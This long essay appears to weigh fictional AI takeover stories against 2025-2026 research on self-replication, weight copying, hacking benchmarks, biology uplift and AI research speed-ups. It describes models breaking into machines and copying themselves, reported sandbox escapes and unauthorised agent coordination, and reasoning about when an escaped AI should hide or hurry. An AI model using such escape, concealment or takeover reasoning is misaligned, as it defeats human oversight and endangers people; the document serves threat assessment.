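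By mid-2025, models could complete hacking tasks that take an expert more than an hour, and their success rate in the self-replication tests had reached 60%. AISI has since found that the length of the hacking tasks they can complete doubles every few months, and that the doubling time has shortened.

The 60% comes from simplified tests. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI's view that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. AISI had also not seen any model try to copy itself spontaneously.

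The institute's benchmark, RepliBench (2025), has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying weights out, setting the model up on new computers, and staying there. According to the summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt is enough to meet that standard. A researcher can easily run ten attempts, but a model trying to escape may be stopped before its tenth if its earlier failures are noticed.

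RepliBench scores the skills separately, so a model could do well on it without being able to use them together. The later benchmark *SOCK* (2025) combines the results of five tasks into a single self-replication score. Neither kind of score shows whether one agent can do the whole job described in the stories.

### One agent, start to finish

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an AI agent could hack into a second computer and copy a model onto it, in more than 1,000 runs. Earlier experimenters had given the model access to the second computer from the start, and one team reached a 70% success rate that way. Palisade's agent had to break in first. Its prompt identified the second computer and included instructions to hack it, copy a model there and start the copy. The second computer ran a small web application with one easily exploited flaw and had no other defences.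 A run counted as a success when the new copy answered questions.

The results changed quickly across three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The table includes only runs in which the model did not refuse the task.

| Model and release date | Runs | Broke in | Copied the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
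| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |

All three got into the target almost every time. They differed in how well they could move a very large file and get unfamiliar software running at the other end, work that the stories usually cover in a sentence. OpenAI's models improved too, from a 0% success rate with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 33% with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The 33% excludes the 46 of 82 runs that GPT-5.4 refused, and counting those as failures lowers its rate to 15%.

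The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them those of Qwen3.5-122B, a model that anyone can download, to copy instead. The Qwen models copied themselves, and the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, on a single data-centre chip.

The same model then spread along a chain of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Each target had a different flaw. The researchers gave one prompt to the first copy, and each new copy attacked the next machine. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped it.

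As in *Agentic Mess*, the copies multiply only if each makes, on average, more than one other before someone deletes it. If one attack in three succeeds, a copy has to attack at least four machines. It seems to have plenty of time, since each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, which allows over 200 attempts.

Finding 200 suitable targets would be much harder. The researchers built theirs to be easy, left login details where real websites rarely keep them, and told the agent which machine to attack. On the open internet, an agent would have to find vulnerable servers with the right chips, which few servers have. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle, but they did not test it. The number of new copies each copy would make in the wild is therefore unknown and could be close to zero.

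### The weights and the way out

A model like Qwen can skip the first step of an escape, getting hold of its own weights, because they are already public. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded a fresh copy from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, instead of transferring its existing one, without any hint that it could. simeon_c's advice to protect the weights from the model itself can't help once a developer has published them. It still makes sense for the strongest models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose weights the companies keep private.

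The size of the file also matters. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and Clippy 50 terabytes, or 420 times as much. To leave during the researcher's eight hours of sleep, Clippy would have to send almost 14 gigabits per second. At that speed, the Qwen file would take just over a minute. MoogleBook often moves huge files, which plausibly explains why no alarm goes off, but that explanation would not work at a company that limits how much data can leave.

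In 2026, AI models got past defences in two real cases. Air and colleagues mention an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited real flaws by itself and got out of its sandbox, though it did not copy its weights. The other incident looks more like *Agentic Mess*. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face over several days and coordinated the attack on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Readers in 2022 could reasonably doubt that a model would get through a developer's barriers at all, but by August 2026 this had happened.

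Clippy also needs flaws that nobody else has found, first in a cryptocurrency and then in Linux. The cryptocurrency flaw is easier to believe. Gwern links the theft to real ones in which currencies lost tens of millions of dollars because a programmer had left out a line of code or pasted in the wrong variable name. Models have also become much better at this kind of work. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete hacking tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience.

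The comparison for Linux is Log4Shell, which Gwern names as the kind of flaw Clippy hopes to find. It was a flaw in Log4j, free software that many Java programs use to record their activity, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw had existed for about eight years before it became public in December 2021, three months before the story. A single serious flaw in software that runs almost everywhere is the most convenient coincidence in the story, but it is plausible.

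### Money and scattered computers

Researchers have published less about the money an escaped AI would need. Palisade's agents needed none because they took over machines instead of renting them. But the prices in Air and colleagues' paper suggest that a small escape would be cheap. A chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year, so one modest fraud could keep a copy running for a long time. Clippy spends $50 million an hour, which at those prices would rent 25 to 50 million such chips, if that many were available. The theft is so large that traders in the story notice it within a day.

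Clippy then moves to hijacked devices, which is the technically weakest part of the plot. The supercomputer programmer who commented on the story thought it absurd that Clippy could run on scattered machines at even 1/100,000 of its original speed. One reason was that special-purpose chips outperform more general ones by a factor of about 100,000 at jobs such as mining Bitcoin. The other was that a message can cross a supercomputer's internal network in under 100 nanoseconds but takes tens of milliseconds to travel between clouds, at least 100,000 times as long.

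Gwern rejected the first reason because the graphics chips in home computers are already the specialised hardware for neural networks. If they had only a ten-thousandth of the power of commercial chips, nobody would bother to train anything on them. Gwern answered the second by citing Leela Zero, a Go program trained on scattered computers, and a project in which volunteers' machines trained a small language model at roughly five times the usual cost. A fivefold loss would reduce the network's advantage over HQU from 100,000-fold to 20,000-fold, which hardly affects the plot. Gwern added that Clippy needs to train its big successor only once and could seize a supercomputer for that.

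How much a longer delay slows a job depends on how often the machines have to stop and wait for each other, so a delay 100,000 times longer doesn't make the whole job 100,000 times slower. Suppose each wait lasts 50 milliseconds. A machine that works for one millisecond between waits takes 51 times as long as it would without waiting, but for a machine that works for an hour between waits, the difference is negligible. Clippy's search for software flaws is like the second case, so the programmer's figure is much too high for it.

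Running one very large model is closer to the first kind. If a hijacked device can hold 10 gigabytes, a single copy of the original Clippy needs 5,000 devices, each with its own slice of the network. Every word the model produces has to pass through all the slices in turn. At 50 milliseconds per step, each word would take more than four minutes. The devices could work on many texts at once, so their total output might still be very large, but any one line of reasoning would be very slow.

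The compressed copies, at 1% of the size, would need 50 devices and take 2.5 seconds per word. In Gwern's story they fit on ordinary smartphones, but 1% of 50 terabytes is 500 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for a phone, even in the story's 20XX setting.

Training one AI model across distant sites has become easier since 2022. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method (2023) lets each group of machines train alone for hundreds of steps before it shares its updates. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training while exchanging about 500 times less data. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used the same approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 clusters across three continents.

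This supports Gwern's view that slow links don't have to ruin a training run. But each of those clusters had eight data-centre chips and room for the whole model, and a phone or home computer has neither. INTELLECT-1 was also small. If each of Clippy's weights takes two bytes, Clippy has 25 trillion weights, 2,500 times as many as INTELLECT-1, and Clippy2 is a thousand times larger still. The programmer was wrong about search but had a much stronger case about training Clippy2 on a billion household devices.

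### Smaller models on cheaper devices

A model that fits on one device avoids the problem of slow links. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied this possibility at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and unbranded television boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got itself or another model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps of replication separately, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in a row.

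The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models did complete the whole sequence. The tests were simplified, and Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match that performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators might be possible soon afterwards.

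Such a replicator would take days to double its number of copies. Growing from one device to Clippy's billion takes 30 doublings, so at three days each it would need three months, even if nobody deleted any copies and vulnerable devices never ran out. That would give defenders a chance to respond, which nobody gets in Gwern's story, where Clippy's worm reaches the public internet in 15 minutes.

Defenders might still find it hard to remove every copy. Gwern observes in the story that old worms never quite vanish from the internet, because some infected machine always survives. Zhou and Freeman make a similar point about their replicator, which would have no central point to shut off and, unlike ordinary malware, could work out how to use unfamiliar devices. This changes the last of the five steps, keeping access to computers, more than the others. In 2025 AISI still counted that step among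 the models' weaknesses, but a population of copies can survive losing most of its machines.

However, a billion television boxes each running a weak model would not add up to Clippy. A model with 9 billion weights can be a serious nuisance without being able to plan a war or design a disease, and making more copies does not make each copy cleverer. In the stories, the most capable AI in the world escapes, whereas researchers have come closest to demonstrating escapes by models well behind the best, because those models are small and public.

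### The defenders have the same tools

The flaw in Linux is still there for Clippy to find because no other system in the story can search code as well. In 2026, several companies sell models that find flaws, and the people responsible for software can use them before attackers do. In January, Anthropic described a project with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that used AI to look for weak points in critical infrastructure so that defenders could fix them before an attack. A model that escaped now would encounter a lot of software that similar models had already checked.

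Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers six months in which the company disrupted a series of hacking operations that relied on Claude, including some by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money and people with political motives. Humans were behind all of these operations, as they were behind Palisade's experiments. For at least the next few years, a person deliberately releasing a self-copying agent seems more likely to cause trouble than a model escaping on its own. Air and colleagues discuss both dangers and point out that a model acting without human help faces additional barriers, such as getting hold of its weights.

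Developers have relaxed their own rules about replication while test scores were rising. Anthropic's safety policy once listed replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. The company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a model's release.

Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until owners install the fix. Much of the real damage comes from publicly known flaws that some owners have not fixed, which is why Anthropic published a study in June 2026 of how much AI speeds up attacks on them. Cheap household devices are a particular worry. The narrator of the Clippy story jokes that the S in "IoT" (internet of things) stands for security.

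Log4Shell is an example of such a race without AI. Attackers were using the flaw on a large scale within days of its becoming public. The maintainers quickly released a fix, but it was incomplete, so they had to release more, and many system owners took months to install them. Even so, no worm took over the internet. In the Clippy story, nobody has time to write a fix, because Clippy finds its flaw and takes over a billion devices on the same Sunday.

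## Pandemics, nanomachines and the need for factories

An AI that has taken over a billion devices still depends on people to fuel the power stations, repair the lines and make new chips. If it leaves people alone, they may find a way to stop it, but if it kills them, its electricity supply soon fails.

An AI that kills everybody needs electricity and repair robots on the first day, and a complete chip industry a few years later. A power grid without operators would probably start to fail within hours or days. Broken fans, disks and cables would become a serious problem over weeks or months. Chips can run for years, but replacing them takes factories that cost billions of dollars and depend on suppliers in many countries.

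### How the stories keep the power on

In simeon_c's 2023 scenario, Magma's model has people build its first robots before it kills everyone. Unexplained epidemics begin a week before people build the robots, which is odd because the model needs healthy workers. The scenario also doesn't explain how the model gets from a few robots to the millions it would need to run mines and power stations.

Clippy2 relies on nuclear war and nanomachines. The nanomachines form an ecosystem of tiny machines, each with a neural network of about 10,000 parameters, which devour, multiply and spread without instructions from Clippy2. Gwern rejects the classic "gray goo", a single virus-sized machine that can take any molecule apart, because physics and chemistry rule it out. Machines that can copy themselves might also build other things, which would solve the factory problem, but Gwern shows them only killing.

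The AIs in the two stories from 2025 prepare better. In Clymer's story, U3 has its hidden industry ready before it releases its diseases. Sable makes people depend on its cancer cures until robots can replace human workers. Sable's plot is the only one in which the disease helps to solve the labour problem. It takes three years, and Sable needs precise control over a virus that has infected most of the world.

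### The argument about factories

One reader of Gwern's forum post had always found manufacturing the hardest part of a hard takeoff to believe, because new kinds of goods need new factories and factories take physical labour. Even if Clippy could work out from published research how to make nanomachines, it would have nothing to make them with. The reader suggested a quieter plan, in which Clippy spends its stolen cryptocurrency on specialised equipment and waits a month for people to assemble it, because an open attack carried a substantial risk that humans would panic and shut everything down. Another reader, Dirichlet-to-Neumann, agreed that people who work with software underestimate the physical world, but expected physical constraints to delay a takeover by only months or a few years.

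PoignardAzur pointed out that power plants would stop soon after the nanomachines started killing people. Clippy would then have to replace coal mines, oil rigs, pipelines, trucks and nuclear plants with whatever robots it could build in a few days, and those robots would need electricity too.

In response, Gwern complained that people kept missing the nuclear war and the plagues, and joked about having to write a whole section on the companies that would supply the synthetic DNA. Gwern also argued that some computers need much less electricity than computers and all of human civilisation, and that Clippy would have plenty of time afterwards to solve the problem of supplying it.

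A rough estimate supports Gwern on the amount of electricity. A billion devices drawing 200 watts each would use 200 gigawatts, about 6% of the world's average output of roughly 3,500 gigawatts. But the devices are in homes and offices all over the world, so the electricity would have to travel through the existing grids, which nobody would be maintaining. Clippy2 could retreat to a few sites with their own power supply. Gwern writes that it moves to more secure hardware and begins manufacturing hardware for its own needs, but covers this in half a sentence and mentions no factory or workers.

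PoignardAzur replied that nobody had forgotten the nuclear war and the plagues, and that, given the story's assumptions, Clippy could certainly kill everybody. PoignardAzur doubted whether it could stay "alive" afterwards. It would spend years rebuilding an economy from rubble, and for at least the first few months its entire supply chain would have to keep working with only the robots it had built beforehand. A badly timed solar storm could destroy it. PoignardAzur accepted that the AI might still succeed in the long run.

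PoignardAzur had the better argument. The objection was about what happens once people are dead, and nuclear war and plague are two more ways to kill them. Nuclear war would make matters worse for Clippy by destroying power stations and factories, which a plague would leave standing.

Gwern's complaint about careless readers is also only partly fair. PoignardAzur's plot summary, written for someone who didn't have time to read the story, mentions nanomachines but neither of the other weapons. The plain text does contain clues to the nuclear war. Gwern's list of human failings includes setting nuclear passwords to eight zeros and launching missiles on a false warning. A little later the "remaining" missiles launch, so others must have been launched earlier.

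The story barely mentions the plague. Gwern lists wearing masks and self-quarantining among the things people are supposed to do, along with brushing their teeth and recycling paper. Just before that, Gwern mentions an imaginary "COVID-ζ" to illustrate how much a very small program can do. Nobody in the story falls ill or orders any DNA. The version on Gwern's website still has no section about the plague.

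### The critique of August 2022

Five months after Gwern's story, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made a broader case against takeover scenarios. The critic thought Yudkowsky, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Cold Takes blog, had all taken practical difficulties too lightly in their essays. Daniel Kokotajlo replied at length in the comments. He strongly disagreed with the conclusions but was glad that somebody had taken the subject seriously.

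The critic first denied that more or cleverer researchers necessarily mean faster science. The number of academic papers published each year had grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no obvious acceleration in progress. The critic also thought AlphaZero, which supporters of rapid takeover liked to cite, was a poor guide to scientific research. The program mastered Go in about a day by playing against itself, but Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see. A scientist can't discover how a cell works by "researching against itself". Kokotajlo answered that the number and intelligence of researchers must still matter a great deal. He cited AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the tendency of prices in many industries to fall predictably as investment accumulates. He added that a society of AIs would exchange ideas much faster than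 a human one.

By 2026, AI had made much faster progress in mathematics than in laboratory biology. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) attributes this to how ideas are tested in each field. A computer can check a mathematical idea almost for free, so an AI can generate huge numbers of ideas and keep the good ones. Biological tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer.

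AI agents also have trouble choosing which tests to run. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading agents the records of 20 real laboratory decisions and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria for a correct answer. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. *LabBench* based its criteria on what the laboratory decided, so an agent with a better idea than the scientists would have lost marks for it.

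This part of the critique applies most strongly to Clippy2, which has working nanomachines within a month of coming into existence. It applies much less to Sable, which invents molecular machines only after three years, when it already has robots and most of the world's computers.

The second part of the critique was about weapons. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build. The critic expected that a nanomachine factory would also take years, however clever its designer, and would be hard to keep secret. The critic also argued that nobody could design a bacterium to kill most of humanity without long experiments on living things. Even an AI that cared nothing for safety would need these experiments, because it would want its weapon to work the first time.

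Kokotajlo compared a superintelligence to a speedrunner, who can finish a video game far faster than an ordinary good player, even without exploiting bugs. Human engineers are slow partly because they are doing something new, and greater intelligence might make up for less experience. The comparison partly undercuts his argument, because speedrunners get fast by playing the same game over and over, and the critic thought an AI would lack that kind of experience.

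Kokotajlo's stronger argument was that an AI would have many options. It could consider nanomachines, fusion, bioengineering and other technologies, and would need only one in which thinking could mostly replace experiments. If ten candidates each had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But the chances may not be independent. If slow physical testing is the obstacle for all ten, they could easily all fail together. Kokotajlo guessed that getting from roughly human-level AI to swarms of nanomachines would take between a day and five years, and that the critic would say something like three to ten years. The ranges overlap, but at the short end of Kokotajlo's, nobody would have time to respond.

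The weapons objection also applies to nanomachines in every story, but it is weaker against disease, because working pathogens already exist in nature. Labour is still a difficulty. *Bioweapon.AI*, a long investigation on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects estimates of the staff of the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which range from about 35,000 to more than 60,000 people. That programme developed many agents and stockpiled them by the ton, which an AI with a single contagious virus would not need to do, but its size gives some idea of how much work it took to turn the science into weapons.

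Finally, the critic doubted that an AI could manipulate large numbers of people. Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers through their presence and their victories, the critic argued, which an AI on a screen can't easily match. An AI that used a human front man would depend on him, and if it used bribes, governments could freeze its money. The critic also questioned where an AI would learn social skills. Kokotajlo replied that many people in history have held power through an official ruler. He expected future AIs to learn social skills by reading the whole internet and chatting with millions of people.

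ChatGPT appeared three months later and proved Kokotajlo right on the last point. The stories of 2023 and 2025 also avoid most of the difficulty, because their AIs seldom lead crowds. Friendlyface advises its users one by one, and Sable-mini befriends lonely people. The point about money holds up better, since Magma's model pays for its robots from a bank account and the plot works only because the bank says nothing about it.

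### Mass death, extinction and an AI that survives

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use AI "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The stories conflate three outcomes, none of which guarantees the next: an AI kills a large part of humanity, it kills everyone, and it keeps operating afterwards.

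| AI | Means of killing | Human survivors | Who keeps the machines running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clippy2 | Nuclear war, nanomachines, a nearly invisible plague | None | Almost entirely left out |
| Magma's model | Robots; the epidemics are unexplained | None | Robots, the first of them built by people |
| U3 | War and engineered diseases | A few, in places U3 manages | Hidden industrial bases and human collaborators |
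| Sable | A virus, then starvation of resources or deliberate killing | None in the end | People at first, then robots |

RAND, an American research organisation known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy, studied the middle outcome in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

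They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, because people live in too many places. This makes the final outcome of the nuclear war in Gwern's story less plausible, but not the damage it would do.

Disease could plausibly cause human extinction, but this would be harder than it sounds. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave about 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to repopulate. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would also fall short of extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much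 stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI could get them made without anyone stopping it.

According to Scientific American, an AI would need four things to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to carry on without them. The last requirement matches PoignardAzur's objection. Vermeer's team included it for a different reason, which is that the AI would have to hunt down the survivors after society collapses. In both cases, the AI needs working machines in a world without human labour.

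RAND's high standard makes the study less reassuring about takeover than about extinction. The 800,000 survivors would matter greatly to the future of the species, but they probably couldn't stop an AI that already had robots and factories, and U3 doesn't try to kill them all.

### Whether AI can supply the skill

An AI that engineers a disease also needs someone to do the physical work. In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, an unsuspecting alien mixes the vials, and in his later essays a human does the job without knowing who the employer is. Researchers concerned about human terrorists have tested something similar, namely whether a person with little training can do difficult laboratory work if an AI explains it.

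AI models help novices substantially with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, though the comparison is a little unfair because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them.

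The results in a real laboratory were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models, with some safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

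Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group got further on average and led at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people using AI became less convinced of its value over the weeks.

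One explanation is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people acquire by doing and can't easily put into words. This would be good news, because advice could not replace that skill. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) warned that safety assessments which rely on this barrier may create a false sense of security. One of its cases was a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. Making explosives differs from making viruses, but the case shows that a determined outsider can learn difficult practical work.

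In November 2026, a reanalysis of the 2025 trial gave their warning more support. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined a task whose first step, choosing materials, could be done entirely on a computer. The original figures suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and that 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded in the lab. Poor practical skill therefore seemed to be the main problem.

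Rodriguez and colleagues found otherwise in the participants' notebooks. Many people had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%. Some of those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Still, the AI models had often given bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Better AI will remove much of the barrier if bad advice was a major cause of the failures.

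Newer trials have not settled how much AI helps people acquire biological weapons. According to *Bioweapon.AI*, Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.53-fold on related tasks in Anthropic's 2025 trials, which led the company to apply stricter safeguards. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, with help from either Reflection's new model or a competitor's. Nobody carried out the plans, and the trial was too small for a statistically significant result. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed.

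These laboratory results all concern novices, but an AI with money could hire experts or use an automated laboratory. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments on DNA. People built it, prepared its chemicals, restocked its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed. The person who requests an experiment may need little skill, but Turner points out that the system still depends on human expertise. PoignardAzur's objection therefore applies to a single laboratory as well as to a world economy.

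Mirror bacteria, U3's most unusual weapon, are further off than any of this. In December 2024, two months before Clymer's story, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating them. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror-image bacteria might escape the defences of people, animals and plants, and few natural predators could eat them. The scientists, some of whom had once hoped to make mirror cells, recommended that nobody do so without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

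The warning makes U3's choice of weapon easier to understand, because an organism that attacks people, crops and livestock but leaves machines alone would suit an AI with its own factories. But the scientists thought that making one was at least a decade away, even with a large investment, and U3 has only two years for its whole campaign.

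## How fast the takeovers run, and why

U3's two years are about 24 times as long as Clippy's whole campaign. Totals like these combine the time the AI takes to become far superhuman with the time it takes to get from its first hostile act to control. The table leaves out *Agentic Mess*, which gives no dates for either period.

| AI | Time to become far superhuman | Time from first hostile act to control |
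|---|---|---|
| Clippy | About a week | About a month |
| Magma's model | Left out | More than two weeks from the first big hack |
| Friendlyface | Left out | More than a year from its launch, with no clear first act |
| ALICE | Less than a year from the first goal-optimising agents | No control yet when the story ends, about two weeks after the escape |
| U3 | Part of about two years | The rest of the two years |
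| Sable | About three years from its escape | Less than three years |

Clippy becomes far superhuman in the middle of its campaign, U3 before its campaign begins, and Sable only after it has won. People who caught Clippy or Sable early might beat it, but U3 doesn't begin its campaign until it is almost sure to win.

### Noticing, agreeing and acting

Before people can stop an AI, they have to notice it, agree on what to do and then do it. Clippy beats them mainly by delaying detection. Nobody takes its software apart until five days after its escape, but the response takes only about a day once it begins.

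Clippy works to lengthen the delay. It hides on infected devices under a dull name that looks like part of the operating system, and Gwern reckons this gains it "entire hours". Its copies then harass the researchers who start studying the worm. One copy can write a reply every second, so it can keep 3,600 people arguing if each gets one reply an hour.

Magma's engineers notice the takeover within a day, but foreign governments won't agree to switch off the model's copies. Better monitoring might have saved the people in Gwern's story, though it wouldn't have stopped Magma's model without an agreement between governments.

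Gwern also gives Clippy a great deal of experience in very little time. A billion devices, each running a simulated world at about normal speed, add up to 31.7 years of practice every second, or about 114,000 years an hour. But the copies practice in parallel and can't build on each other's lessons until they exchange updates. Each exchange takes several hours, so the network has time for perhaps one or two dozen rounds between Monday and Thursday.

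The known economic effects in Gwern's story account for less of the takeover's speed than they seem to. In many industries, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. Gwern assumes a 10% fall per doubling and 16 doublings, which leaves the cost of a task at 0.9¹⁶, or about a fifth, of what it was. That saving is too small to turn decades of training into days.

### Clippy's choice

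After its escape, Clippy has to decide whether to hide or hurry, which depends on whether anyone has noticed it. Clippy is almost sure that nobody has, because it still exists. It hurries anyway, because it could be wrong and the reward is enormous.

Gwern calls this an understandable mistake, and arguably an unavoidable one. A little arithmetic suggests that Clippy could have avoided it. Let q be the probability that somebody has noticed, S the chance that stealth succeeds if nobody has, and F the chance that a rush succeeds in either case. If stealth always fails once somebody has noticed, rushing is better only when:

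F > (1 − q) × S

If S is 90% and F is 60%, q has to be more than one in three for moving fast to be better than hiding. An AI that is sure nobody has seen it should therefore hide. The size of the reward doesn't affect this choice, because it is the same under both plans. It did matter a few hours earlier, when HQU was comparing conquest with the small reward for its assigned work.

Clippy could also have taken a middle course by copying itself to a few dozen neglected servers and then waiting, since the danger comes from having only one copy. It does make more copies on Friday, but it never reconsiders its decision not to wait. Gwern adds that Clippy loses reward with every nanosecond of delay, but a few years matter little to a machine that expects to collect reward for centuries. Competition would be a better reason to hurry, since another laboratory might build a rival while Clippy was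 hiding. Sable sabotages other AI companies because it worries about this.

U3 and Friendlyface can wait because people trust them. Each month of good behaviour brings Friendlyface more users and data centres, and gives U3 a larger role in its company's research. If they rushed, they would lose these advantages. Waiting still carries some risk, because someone might learn to read their goals or replace them with a newer model.

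### Mukobi's figures

U3 and ALICE become superhuman because AI takes over the work of improving AI. In Mukobi's story, DeepMind automates about half of its AI research in August 2024 and makes progress twice as fast. The automated share rises to 80%, then 90%, then higher. By December, progress is dozens, maybe hundreds, of times faster than humans could manage alone.

If AI does a share p of the work instantly, people still have to do the remaining 1 − p, so the speed-up is 1/(1 − p). In the comments, Mukobi called this speed-up the main crux, because it determines how long 20 years' worth of human engineering would take with AI's help.

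| Share automated | Speed-up | Time needed for 20 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 10 years |
| 80% | 5 times | 4 years |
| 90% | 10 times | 2 years |
| 99% | 100 times | About 10 weeks |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | About a week |

Mukobi's August figure exactly fits the formula, which also explains why LevAIthan was so slow. A speed-up of 24 times, the least that "dozens" could mean, requires about 96% automation, and one of 200 times requires 99.5%. The last few percentage points matter most, because going from 98% to 99% doubles the pace, as much as going from no automation to 50%.

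The formula assumes that the automated work takes no time. But much of AI research consists of training models and waiting for the results, and a training run takes the chips the same time however quickly somebody thought of it. If AI does 90% of the work but only ten times as fast as people, the speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5 times instead of 10.

The supply of chips is another limit. Kwa (2026), a note by a researcher at METR, accounts for it with a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. To estimate how much faster overall progress becomes, the rule multiplies the researchers' speed-up, raised to the power 0.55, by the growth in compute, raised to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, researchers must get about 3.5 times as much done to double the overall pace. By this rule, researchers who worked 100 times as fast on the same chips would speed up progress only about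 13 times, and 20 years of progress would take about 19 months. Mukobi avoids the problem by writing that the laboratories have more compute by the summer than they know how to use.

The formula may be too pessimistic in another respect. It treats the work that people still do as a strict bottleneck, but researchers can sometimes use extra code to save effort elsewhere. If coding took half their time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, they would have no use for more than twice as much code. Yet Anthropic's contributors each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa estimates that AI coding tools help a researcher there get about 2.5 times as much done. Others at METR disagree, and the estimate would be too high if much of the new code is long-winded or barely useful.

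### What METR measured at Anthropic

To look for such a speed-up inside a leading company, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

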